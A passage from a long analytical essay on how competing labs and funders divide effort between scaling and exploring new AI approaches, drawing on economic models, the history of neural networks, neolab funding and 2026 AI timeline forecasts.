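Suppose a rival company will pay for the same tenfold scale-up whatever the funder does. If the funder only wants somebody to build human-level AI, a second scale-up adds very little, because the rival's attempt will show whether that much effort is enough. With the twenty exploratory projects, there would still be a 12% chance that a different approach is needed and one of them finds it, or 6% on the pessimistic figures (all of these are invented). A company that wants to build human-level AI first may prefer the scale-up, because matching the rival would give it roughly half of the scale-up's 11% chance of success, while staying out would leave all of that chance to the rival.

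A single planner could decide who does what. Economists and philosophers have modelled what separate organisations do instead, and their answers differ mainly because they assume different things about what each organisation can see and who benefits from a success.

### Waiting for others to pay

The stopping rule in the previous section was for a team working alone. Cripps and colleagues mostly study several players who face the same choice between safe work and a risky method. The method is either good for everyone and succeeds at random times, or bad for everyone and never succeeds. All the players see what the others try and the results, so each failure makes everyone more pessimistic, and the first success leads them all to adopt the method. One of the paper's examples is oil companies deciding whether to drill at a new site.

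Every player benefits from an experiment, but only one pays for it. When the players are close to giving up, another experiment can be worth more than its cost to the group and less than its cost to whoever runs it. If N players worked together, they should continue until the probability that the method is good falls to

p*_N = μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs)

Here s is the yearly income from safe work, g is the average yearly income from the risky method if it is good, and μ is the discount rate divided by λ, the rate of success. The threshold falls as N rises, because more players share the benefit. But players who act only for themselves and all behave alike stop at the single-player threshold, however many there are.

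Suppose, with invented numbers, that s = 1, g = 3, λ = 0.1 a year and the discount rate is 10%, and that everyone starts with a 50% belief in the method.

| | Belief at which work stops | Total work without a success | Chance of abandoning a good method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | 20% | 13.9 lab-years | 25% |
| Ten labs acting separately | 20% | 13.9 lab-years | 25% |
| Ten labs acting together | 4.3% | 30.9 lab-years | 4.5% |

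The nine extra labs add nothing to the total unless they cooperate. They do better if they take turns, since sharing the burden more evenly brings results sooner, but with a limited number of turns they still stop at 20%. Das, Klein and Schmid (2019), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, find a similar result for two players with different abilities. Every equilibrium of the type they consider has the same total amount of experimentation, though some resolve the question faster.

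This model fits charities and governments better than companies, because in it one player's breakthrough doesn't hurt the others, whereas a company that falls behind loses customers. In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, Malueg and Tsutsui (1997) study firms racing for an innovation without knowing how hard it is. These firms also become less optimistic and may quit, but for a given level of optimism, more rivals tend to make each firm spend more. One would therefore expect AI companies to race where a lead is worth money, and to leave the work to others where a result is easy to copy, as is often the case in early research on a new approach.

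### When a rival's progress is good news

Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, considers a race with an intermediate stage and an unknown hazard rate. When a rival completes the first stage, a firm is less likely to win. But it also learns that the project may be easier than it thought, which can outweigh the bad news.

In an invented example, two labs compete for a prize worth 100. Each has to make two advances, one after the other, and spends 1.5 a year on the work. An advance takes a lab five years on average if the target is easy and fifty if it is hard. After a long period without results, both labs think there is only a 20% chance that the target is easy. If both carried on until one won, each would have an even chance of the prize, and so expected winnings of 50, but the race would last an expected 51 years and cost each lab 77, so neither should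 commit itself to carrying on to the end.

Then one lab makes the first advance. An advance is ten times as likely at any given moment if the target is easy, so the probability that it is easy rises to 71%. The other lab must now make two advances before its rival makes one, which halves its chance of winning to 25%. But it expects the race to last only 13 more years and cost it 20, so the rival's advance has made continuing worthwhile when the lab would otherwise have given up.

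The leader might prefer to keep such news to itself. Choi suggests that the model could explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation, presumably because using it would encourage their competitors.

How far a lab can catch up also depends on what it keeps from its earlier work. In many models of races, past effort has no influence on today's chance of success. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, drops that assumption and finds that, under some conditions, the lagging firm tries to catch up. AI laboratories accumulate knowledge, computers and data, so a lab that has fallen behind can still build on what it has.

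### Credit for being first

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that method I is more promising than method II, so they all sensibly use method I. The chemists are "still working on the problem" because only method II could have solved it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 chemists can use either of two methods, only one of which can work. With unlimited effort, method I has a 60% chance of success and method II a 30% chance. With n chemists, a method reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−kn) of its full chance, where k measures how quickly the chance rises with effort. With k = 0.1, the community has a 60% chance of success if everyone uses method I. A planner would put 53 or 54 chemists on method I and the rest on method II, which raises the chance to 89%.

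Kitcher then replaces these high-minded chemists with selfish ones who want the prize for solving the problem. If a method works, each person using it is equally likely to win, so each person's share of the chance shrinks as more people use the method. Some therefore move to method II even though they think it is worse. Roughly p₁N/(p₁ + p₂) of them end up on method I, where p₁ and p₂ are the full chances of the two methods and N is the number of chemists. That is about two thirds of them here, and the community's chance of success is again 89%, almost as high as under the planner.

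Competition for a prize can fail to spread researchers across methods if a method needs a critical mass. Suppose each method needs 30 people to reach its full chance of success, and the first few add very little. A chemist who moved alone from the crowded method to another would have about a 0.1% chance of the prize, compared with 0.6% for staying, so nobody moves. But eight people who moved together would have a 5% chance between them, or slightly more than 0.6% each. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors can help by taking their staff with them when they change direction.

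*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) describes simulations in which mavericks, who avoid what others have done, make the followers around them more productive, so a mixture of the two works well in many fields.

Prizes attract AI researchers to unfashionable ideas, and investors now offer very large ones. But Kitcher's chemists can change method whenever they like, whereas someone who wants to train a new kind of large AI model must first persuade a company or an investor to pay for the computers. Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer, which is true of a molecule's structure but not of human-level AI.

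### What laboratories hide

The assumption that everyone sees everyone else's results fits AI companies worst. Companies reveal their successes when they sell them, and they rarely publish their failures. This gives them less reason to wait for each other's results, but it also means they repeat each other's mistakes.

Suppose five companies can each run four of the twenty exploratory projects in the invented example. If they coordinate, they cover all twenty. If each secretly picks four at random, they cover only about 13 for the same total cost, and the chance that a new approach is needed and found falls from 12% to about 8%.

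Secrecy is far from complete, because people who change jobs know a good deal about what their old employer tried and dropped, even if they keep the details confidential. According to Mint, Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up co-founded by former senior OpenAI executive Mira Murati, lost two other founders to OpenAI in January 2026 and one to Meta a few months earlier.

A rival's spending is much easier to see than its results. A company that sees a rival order more computers may conclude that the rival has had encouraging results. The rival may be drawing the same conclusion about the company, so both could keep spending even though neither has had such results.

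### From the perceptron to AlexNet

Neural networks are the obvious historical test, because researchers gave up on them more than once before the networks came to dominate the field. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a simple network that learned by adjusting the strength of its connections. Transformer quotes the New York Times predicting that the machine would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

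In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network with a single layer of adjustable connections can't compute some simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can, but there was no widely known way to train them, and Minsky and Papert doubted that studying them would be productive. By the early 1970s most AI researchers were writing rules by hand. For example, they asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then statements.

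Interest in neural networks returned in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to work out how much each connection in a many-layered network contributes to an error. In the 1990s banks used LeCun's networks to read cheques. Many researchers then left neural networks again for other statistical methods, which did as well or better on the small data sets of the time.

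In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network, later known as AlexNet, in a competition to identify the objects in photographs. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. They had trained it for about a week on two graphics cards made for video games, using 1.2 million labelled images. Within a few years, most researchers in computer vision had switched to neural networks.

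No funding decision in 1970 could have produced AlexNet in 1980, because neither the necessary hardware nor the labelled images existed yet. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations. The IBM computer on which Rosenblatt first simulated the perceptron could do about 12,000 additions a second, so it would have needed more than a million years.

By contrast, a larger community would probably have noticed the training method, backpropagation, sooner. Seppo Linnainmaa published the mathematics behind it in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in his 1974 thesis, but hardly anyone took it up for another decade. Noticing it sooner might have brought useful small networks, such as the cheque readers, several years earlier. So it was reasonable for most researchers to leave the field, but too many did. One would expect the same of Kitcher's chemists when a method needs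 a critical mass of researchers.

A few people did stay, and from 2004 a Canadian research institute, CIFAR, funded a small programme on neural networks that Hinton led. Kitcher gives a similar case from geology, where Alexander du Toit kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s although physicists seemed to have shown it was impossible. These stories are easy to remember because the minority turned out to be right. Kitcher also approves of Joseph Priestley, who wrongly defended the phlogiston theory of burning long after most chemists had dropped it. A funder who supports stubborn minorities should expect far more of them to be wrong than right.

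### The Lighthill report

In Britain, a single public body, the Science Research Council, paid for much of the academic research on AI. It asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess that research, and published his report in 1973. Lighthill saw value in practical automation and in using computers to study the brain. He was much less impressed by the work meant to connect the two, which was mostly about building robots and general problem-solvers. He argued that its methods worked on toy problems but failed on real ones because the number of possibilities grows explosively with the size of the problem.

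The Council then cut its support, and only a few British universities kept substantial AI groups. The report was probably not the only cause of this decline, though people often blame it alone. The Council already had doubts when it commissioned the report, and American funders were also becoming less generous. Large-scale public funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, a response to Japan's plans for a new generation of computers.

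Lighthill was mostly right about the methods of his time. He was not judging neural networks in particular, so his report is poor evidence that a funder stopped work on the approach that eventually succeeded. It does show the risk of having one planner. When one body makes nearly all the decisions, it can avoid duplication, but nobody makes up for its errors. Research survived the British cuts largely because other countries had their own funders.

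### Copying o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It published graphs showing that o1 did better with more reinforcement learning and with more computation when answering, but it hid the model's full reasoning and didn't explain the training method. By the end of December, Google and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had released previews of their own reasoning models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download and which roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Anthropic and xAI released reasoning models in February.

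This is very close to Choi's good news. Before o1, a company that wanted better reasoning had to choose among many ideas without knowing whether any would work at scale. After o1, it knew that something like reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked, which was a large part of the information. OpenAI had kept the details secret, but the company could keep trying until it found them.

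However, the news had less effect than the four-month gap between o1 and R1 suggests. Several of these companies were already working on similar ideas, and DeepSeek had published a reinforcement learning method for mathematical reasoning early in 2024. Some would have developed similar models anyway, though probably later and with less money.

DeepSeek also described two methods that hadn't worked for it, which companies rarely do. One was rewarding each step of the reasoning, and the other was a kind of tree search. Other teams could then use this information to decide whether to try the same methods, as in the model of Cripps and colleagues, where failures are public.

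Quick copying both discourages and helps exploration. The company that pays for a discovery gets only a few months' lead, which is a reason to let someone else pay. But once the discovery is known, far more people work on it than the company could have employed. Most of them work on the same thing, so a success that draws effort into the field can also take effort away from other approaches that might have worked.

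### The research-first start-ups

Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, thinks the field has returned to an age of research like the one from 2012 to 2020. His company, Safe Superintelligence, is one of the "neolabs", start-ups that put long-term research ahead of products. He told an interviewer in November 2025 that he wanted to investigate some promising ideas, and Mint notes that he didn't promise a breakthrough, a product or any revenue.

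| Company | Aim | Money raised | Latest round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Safe superintelligence, by undisclosed methods | 8 billion dollars | 2026 |
| Discovery Loop | Automating research, starting with machine learning | 1.2 billion | December 2026 |
| Flapping Airplanes | Training AI with less data and computation | 1.18 billion | October 2026 |
| AMI Labs | World models | 1.03 billion | March 2026 |
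| Humans& | AI that helps people work together | 480 million | January 2026 |
| Noeri | Self-improving AI | 110 million | November 2026 |

Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* gives the total for Safe Superintelligence, which includes 5 billion dollars from Nvidia, and cites The Economist as its source. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports the figure for AMI Labs, LeCun's new company, which was less than three months old at the time. EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) gives the figure for Discovery Loop, and Dina's *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (2026) gives the one for Noeri, a company started by Stanford professors.

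Flapping Airplanes had 11 employees when it raised its first $180 million in January 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that it raised another $1 billion in October at a $6 billion valuation. The valuation is much less informative than the amount raised. EconoTimes' *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion; Bloomberg Reports $6 Billion Valuation* (2026) says the company announced only the amount raised, and a valuation doesn't give the company money for experiments.

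Estimates of the number of neolabs and their funding vary widely. Singh reports that The Economist counted 29 neolabs that started within two years and raised 23 billion dollars. The venture firm Leonis Capital counted 119 that had raised 94.3 billion since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese version of the firm's report. Leonis Capital's count includes robotics and AI for science, which explains at least some of the difference.

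The largest companies spend far more than the neolabs raise. Sarma and colleagues put four firms' spending on AI infrastructure at over 300 billion dollars a year in 2025, and those firms have raised their plans since. The 29 neolabs counted by The Economist raised about 11.5 billion dollars a year, or 4% of that 2025 figure. On Leonis Capital's wider count, the share is closer to 12%. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 alone at about 50 billion dollars, more than twice what the 29 neolabs raised in two years.

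These percentages make exploration look smaller than it is. Much of the infrastructure serves customers rather than research, and the large laboratories also explore. Google DeepMind has been working on world models since at least the start of 2025. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he would bet that there is "another new architecture to find" that will bring as big a gain as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Marcus treats this as a retreat in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, but Altman may equally be describing what OpenAI is looking for. If OpenAI spent a tenth of its 2026 computing commitments on such a search, it would spend 5 billion dollars, more than AMI Labs, Flapping Airplanes and Discovery Loop have raised combined.

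### More companies or more approaches

There is some evidence that AI research narrowed as deep learning took over. In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Joel Klinger and colleagues found that the variety of topics in research papers had stopped growing, and that companies' research was less varied than universities' and had more influence. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, rather than because it is the best. Graphics cards helped neural networks in this way in 2012, and chips designed for language models may now be holding back competing approaches.

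Both works are older than the neolabs, which have clearly brought money to ideas that had little funding. A group with a plan for training AI on much less data could hardly have raised a billion dollars in 2020. The new companies also solve Kitcher's problem of the lone deserter, because researchers can leave together. Four senior people left Google together to start Discovery Loop, which already employs 43, according to Inc. Russia.

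But a new company doesn't necessarily take a new approach. Discovery Loop and Noeri want to use AI to improve AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to do. Reflection AI raised 2 billion dollars in October 2025 to build an open-source model, so it counts as a neolab, but its approach isn't obviously different. Of the companies in the table, AMI Labs and Flapping Airplanes have the clearest claim to be exploring in the sense used here. Safe Superintelligence may be exploring too, but it hasn't said what it is doing.

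The investors aren't very independent of each other or of the large companies. Nvidia has invested in Safe Superintelligence, AMI Labs, Flapping Airplanes and Noeri, and Google's parent company has invested in Discovery Loop. For a company whose main business depends on the present approach, such investments are a cheap way to learn early if another approach starts to work. This overlap also means many of these projects could lose their funding at once if a few investors changed their minds.

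That could happen for reasons unrelated to the research. Leonis Capital compares neolabs to biotechnology companies, which also spend years on research before they earn anything. A drug must pass a series of clinical trials, and investors revalue the company after each one. Neolabs have no such tests, so investors judge them by their founders, by who agrees to join, and by how eager other investors are. Actors in the models learn from each other's results, but these investors are mostly learning from each other's enthusiasm. If that enthusiasm fell, they would learn very little about whether the approaches work.

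The money may also draw researchers away from universities, where they could have tried stranger ideas. Stefano Ermon, a Stanford professor, told Mint that academia was losing more people than at any time in his ten years of teaching. He had raised $50 million for a company that generates text with diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. This is an alternative to the usual method, and Ermon probably has more computers to develop it with than he would have had at Stanford. But a researcher who leaves for a company is less likely to work on an idea that no investor would fund.

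More approaches probably have serious funding in late 2026 than in 2020, but their number has grown much more slowly than the number of companies or the amount of money. A funder who wants to add something can't assume that the alternatives as a group are neglected. World models, for example, already have a billion-dollar company and a team at Google DeepMind, so another 450 units would probably do more for an approach that has neither.

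## Turning difficulty and effort into dates

People who plan budgets or regulations need dates rather than amounts of effort. A forecaster can convert effort into dates by combining the chance of success at each amount of effort with a forecast of how quickly effort will grow.

### How growth sets the chance per year

The log-uniform prior gives every remaining order of magnitude the same chance of containing the threshold. If R orders of magnitude remain today and effort grows by g orders of magnitude in a particular year, that year covers a fraction g/R of them. If scaling suffices, the chance of success in that year, measured from today, is therefore

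g / R

With three orders of magnitude left and growth of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, the chance of success is 20% in each of the next five years. The hazard rate, which is the chance of success in a year given no success in earlier years, rises from 20% in the first year to 25%, 33%, 50% and finally 100%, because fewer orders of magnitude remain each year.

The formula doesn't include the current level of effort, except that past effort determines how many orders of magnitude are left. Suppose a field has put in 1,000 units and adds another 250 every year (invented figures). Its total effort grows by 0.10 orders of magnitude in the first year but by only 0.03 in the tenth. Even if annual effort is large, the chance of success therefore shrinks each year when that effort stays the same. To keep the chance constant, the field has to keep multiplying its effort.

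The Pareto prior gives a similar relation, in which the hazard rate is α times the growth rate of effort. With α = 0.15 and the same growth of 0.6 a year, the chance of success is 19% each year, however many years have already passed without success.

### Dates for the invented example

After three failed tenfold increases, the funder gives "scaling suffices" a one in three chance, and three orders of magnitude remain. Suppose effort grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year for three years, which is a fourfold increase each year, and by 0.1 a year afterwards, or about 26%. (All the numbers in this example are still invented.)

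By year 3, effort will have covered 1.8 of the three remaining orders of magnitude. If scaling suffices, the chance that it has succeeded by then is 1.8/3, or 60%. The overall chance is a third of that, or 20%. The next seven years add only 0.7 orders of magnitude, which brings the overall chance to 28% by year 10.

There is also a two in three chance that a different approach is needed. Suppose researchers have a 3% chance each year of finding one, and then need five years to develop it. To succeed by year 10, they must find it by year 5, which has a 14% chance. Multiplying by two thirds gives 9%, which brings the total chance of success by year 10 to 37%.

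The funder and others might react to the slowdown by moving effort into exploration. If, after year 3, that raised the chance of finding a new approach to 10% a year, the total by year 10 would be 45%.

| Years from now | By scaling | By a new approach | Total | Total if effort moves to exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 22% | 0% | 22% | 22% |
| 10 | 28% | 9% | 37% | 45% |
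| 15 | 33% | 18% | 51% | 71% |
| 30 | 33% | 36% | 69% | 94% |

Success has an almost 7% chance of coming in each of the first three years. If effort doesn't move to exploration, no later year has as high a chance, yet the median date is nearly fifteen years away. Reporting only the median would hide that success is most likely to come either soon or much later.

The long tail also moves the median later if early success doesn't come. After three years without success, the chance that scaling suffices falls from one third to one sixth, and the rapid growth is over. The median would then be about nineteen years away, rather than the original fifteen. Someone who published both forecasts might seem to have changed their mind, but they would only have ruled out the early dates that had passed.

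The AI Futures Project, a group that regularly publishes AI forecasts, gives a similar explanation for the long tail in its results. It expects computation and the number of researchers to grow more and more slowly over time, so the remaining probability spreads over more years.

The empty years for the new approach arise partly because the assumptions imply that nobody has already found a suitable approach and started to develop it. If one of today's start-ups has done so, the exploration route could succeed well before year 5.

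### Whether a new approach means a distant date

Many people who doubt that language models can reach human-level AI conclude that it is far away. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would reach AGI by 2040. If scaling didn't work, he thought AGI would take much longer.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, disputes that last step. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. Language models built on the transformer are nine years old, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine more years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a wait of about sixteen years for an advance as big as deep learning. Because the distribution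 is skewed, the rule also gives a 25% chance of the smaller advance within three years and of the larger one within about five.

Lindy's law is the Pareto prior with α = 1 and years as the measure of effort. After *a* years without a new advance, the chance of one in the next *m* years is *m*/(*a* + *m*), so after nine years the chance of one in the next three is 3/12, or 25%. In the invented example, this rule would raise the chance of finding a new approach within five years from 14% to 36%, and the total chance by year 10 from 37% to 52%.

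Alexander considers the objection that each advance is harder to find than the last because researchers take the easy ideas first. He replies that fields also gain researchers, which has usually kept the time between advances roughly constant. Because AI research has grown unusually fast, he thinks Lindy's law probably overestimates the wait.

However, the next advance as big as the transformer may not be the one that human-level AI needs. If only one in three such advances were enough, the chance that the next one arrives within five years and is the right one would be about 12%, close to the 14% in the example. The rule is also very imprecise. Someone who applied it in 2009 to the multi-layer networks of 1967, another of Alexander's landmarks, would have expected to wait 42 more years, but Alexander dates the arrival of deep learning to 2010.

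He also expects development to be quick. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they have now built the computers. Cutting the development time in the example from five years to two would raise the total by year 10 from 37% to 42%. If effort also moved to exploration after year 3, the total would be 59%.

Development time is hard to predict from history because it has varied widely. Language models were solving olympiad mathematics problems seven years after OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, but more than forty years passed between the first publication of backpropagation and AlexNet. Today's computers and general software would speed up work on a new approach, but tools built specifically for language models might not.

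Alexander's most ambitious argument is that extrapolating the progress of language models may work for forecasting AGI even if these models can't reach it. He expects large companies to ignore new approaches while scaling still works. If it stops working, he expects them to spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, and he predicts in Astral Codex Ten that scaling will then continue "from wherever it left off".

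Reasoning models are a fair precedent, but OpenAI built them on top of a language model. A completely different approach has its own unknown difficulty, and a company can't infer from the computers it owns how many orders of magnitude that approach needs. Researchers who gave up on neural networks in the 1970s didn't find a replacement in a few months. Alexander has shown that an early date is possible even if a new approach is needed, but not that needing one makes hardly any difference to the date.

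### Whether a new approach could arrive abruptly

Some AI safety researchers expect a new approach to go from apparently irrelevant to far beyond human ability in two years or less. They point to the human brain, in which much of the cortex seems to use the same learning method for everything from vision to language. The instructions for building the brain fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. They infer that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet.

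Language models became useful early because they learn by imitating a huge amount of human writing. A system that had to work things out for itself might do nothing impressive until its designers had nearly finished it. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from scratch by playing against itself, needed little further work to go from skilled to superhuman play. If such a system also needed far less computation than language models, a small group could develop it without spending enough to attract notice.

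Critics reply that a weak version of the approach would come first. Researchers could combine it with language models, so its benefits would appear gradually in the existing trends. The first working version would probably also be inefficient, which would favor companies with a lot of computers. AI also took years to pass through the range of human ability at chess and Go, even though a single training run of AlphaZero did so quickly.

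The critics' argument from evolution is weaker. Evolution must have built the brain in steps that each helped the animal, which suggests that partial versions of the brain's learning method work. But researchers copying the parts of a finished design may get nothing useful until they add the last one, as with a steam engine. The disagreement therefore depends on whether an incomplete version could do something valuable that language models can't.

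In the example, shortening the development time from five years to one raises the total by year 10 only from 37% to 44%. An abrupt arrival matters more for how much warning people get, because someone who watched only the growth of computation would see nothing unusual beforehand.

### Whether anyone can forecast a new approach

*From AGI to ASI* calls it "near impossible" to predict true paradigm shifts and their effects. A more philosophical version of this view is that nobody can predict the content of a discovery without already having made it. Of the routes to more advanced AI that the paper considers, only scaling lets forecasters fit a model to past data.

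That argument applies more to what the discovery will be than to when it will come. An insurer can't know which houses will burn down next year but can still estimate how many will. In AI, though, there have been very few comparable discoveries, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the chance of the discovery is 1% or 10% a year.

Leaving the exploration route out of a forecast amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which would reduce the total probability by year 10 in the example from 37% to 28%. *From AGI to ASI* also warns against ignoring paradigm shifts just because they are hard to forecast. It is more sensible to show the result for several discovery rates and admit that the choice between them is mostly judgement.

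### Money, power and data

The fourfold yearly growth in the example matches the trend for the largest training runs over the last decade. *From AGI to ASI* attributes it to computation per dollar, which has grown by a factor of about 1.5 each year, and spending on chips, which has grown by a factor of about 2.5. Better algorithms have also cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. These three trends together give a roughly tenfold yearly increase in effective computation, which counts efficiency gains as if they were extra hardware.

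A forecaster can use either measure, but has to use the same one for the distance and the speed. If three orders of magnitude of ordinary computation remain, and better algorithms would provide one of them, then using a distance of two while also raising the growth rate to a full order of magnitude a year counts the better algorithms twice.

About two thirds of the growth in ordinary computation comes from rising spending, which can't continue for long. If the four large firms' infrastructure spending of 300 billion dollars in 2025 grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would reach about 29 trillion dollars in 2030, close to the yearly output of the American economy. If spending stopped rising and chips kept improving at the same rate, computation would grow by about 0.18 orders of magnitude a year. The 0.1 in the example is lower still, so it would require something else to get worse too,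 such as the rate at which chips improve.

Limits on electricity can slow growth in computing capacity even while companies keep building power plants. Suppose a company has one gigawatt for its computers and adds another gigawatt every year. With the same chips, its capacity grows by 0.30 orders of magnitude in the first year, 0.18 in the second and 0.10 in the fourth. By the fourth year, the chance of success per year has therefore fallen by two thirds.

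A shortage of data can have the same effect, because computation is of limited use to a language model without enough material to learn from. In Patel's essay, which is written as a debate, the sceptic claims that the field has 100,000 times less data than it needs, and the believer answers that models will generate useful data themselves. *From AGI to ASI* also expects high-quality text to run out later this decade, and suggests simulations and interactive environments as possible substitutes. The sceptic's objection assumed a fixed relation between data and results. It has weakened since 2023 because reasoning models learn partly from their own attempts at problems.

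*From AGI to ASI* considers it plausible that effective computation will grow another thousandfold, or three orders of magnitude, by the end of the decade without major obstacles, but says the current approach may equally reach its natural limits by then. A forecaster therefore needs a view on power and finance as well as on AI.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies can also slow down on purpose. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it said it would also pause other training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. By late November it had released new models again, according to *AI #196*, one of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly reviews of AI news.

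Pauses this short hardly change the dates. In the example, stopping all growth in effort for two weeks during the first three years would reduce the chance of success by year 3 by about a quarter of a percentage point. A pause at only one company would probably have a smaller effect, since its rivals can continue. Builders can also keep working on data centres while training stops, so the next training run may make up some of the lost growth.

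A long pause by every company would matter much more. If effort stopped growing for one of the three fast years, and the money still ran short at the end of year 3, the chance that scaling had succeeded by then would drop from 20% to 13%. If investors waited out the pause, the chance would still reach 20%, but a year later. The pause would also give people time to look for other approaches, depending on which kinds of research it covered.

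A deliberate slowdown needs an agreed measure of speed. Zvi reports that OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and proposed that companies use this to pace themselves. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. It is easy to compare over time if the test stays the same, but it reflects little of the improvement from later stages of training, which produced much of the progress of reasoning models.

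### AI systems doing AI research

If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, effort could grow faster each year instead of more slowly. *From AGI to ASI* treats this as a possible route to explosive growth, but notes that forecasters have no historical precedent to fit a model to. The evidence so far for such a speedup comes mainly from the companies developing AI.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) rely most heavily on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work because of AI. Surveys of Anthropic's employees put the uplift at 1.25 times for a model from September 2025 and 4 times for one the company was using internally by February 2026. The surveys weren't quite comparable, because the earlier one covered 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool. A study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems,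 found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought its method had excluded some of the people who benefited most.

Daniel Kokotajlo's own estimate for August 2026 was an uplift of 2 times, meaning a doubling of speed. His simple forecast subtracts one from the uplift, so that zero means no help from AI, and assumes that the remainder doubles every five months. He forecasts when the uplift will reach 20 times, because he thinks a company would then rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

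The date depends heavily on the starting figure. It moves to about May 2029 with METR's 1.2 times, which makes the remainder start at 0.2, and to September 2027 with the employees' 4 times. People often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and employees of an AI company have a reason to be optimistic about its product. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this bias but points out that a constant bias wouldn't explain why the reported uplift rose so quickly.

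Faster programming also doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount, since researchers have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. Suppose computation adds 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and better algorithms add 0.5, roughly as in *From AGI to ASI*. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress but didn't change the growth in computation, total growth would rise from 1.1 to 1.6 orders of magnitude a year, an increase of less than half.

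In November 2026, METR published an estimate of overall progress at Anthropic, based on the company's internal data. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This is better evidence than a survey, because an outside organisation examined the company's results. But a Japanese news report, HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026), notes that the estimate covers tasks that can be clearly graded and that METR couldn't publish some of the underlying data.

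Google has described the same process less precisely. *2027*, a personal newsletter by The Random Archivist, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The newsletter also reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors he expected further acceleration over the next year. Both men have an interest in making Google's research sound productive, and neither gave a measurement in these remarks.

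In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that progress on real work has been much slower. He uses data from inside OpenAI on how long a task AI can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a person would need. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than forecasts based on benchmarks predicted, and the gap was widening. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer must be able to grade them, whereas research work inside a company is messy.

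Both findings can be true, because METR measured gradable tasks at Anthropic, while Naam's data concern real work at OpenAI and Google. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data on its own real work, so outsiders can't check whether the acceleration there extends to messy tasks. Naam's measure is more relevant to human-level AI, which has to do both kinds of task. However, a steady trend in research often looks uneven over a period as short as four months.

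Even a real acceleration may not last. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project mentions a rumour that companies had fallen behind on improvements to pretraining, and that catching up might produce unusually fast progress in 2026. In the example, a one-time jump of 0.3 orders of magnitude would add about 3 percentage points to the chance of success. Permanently doubling the growth rate would bring the 20% chance forward from year 3 to the middle of year 2, and scaling would reach its upper limit in two and a half years instead of fifteen. The measurements published so far can't rule out a temporary jump, so a forecaster should give substantial weight to both a temporary jump and a lasting acceleration.

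### Current forecasts

The forecasts that people published in 2026 are far apart, but they also concern different events.

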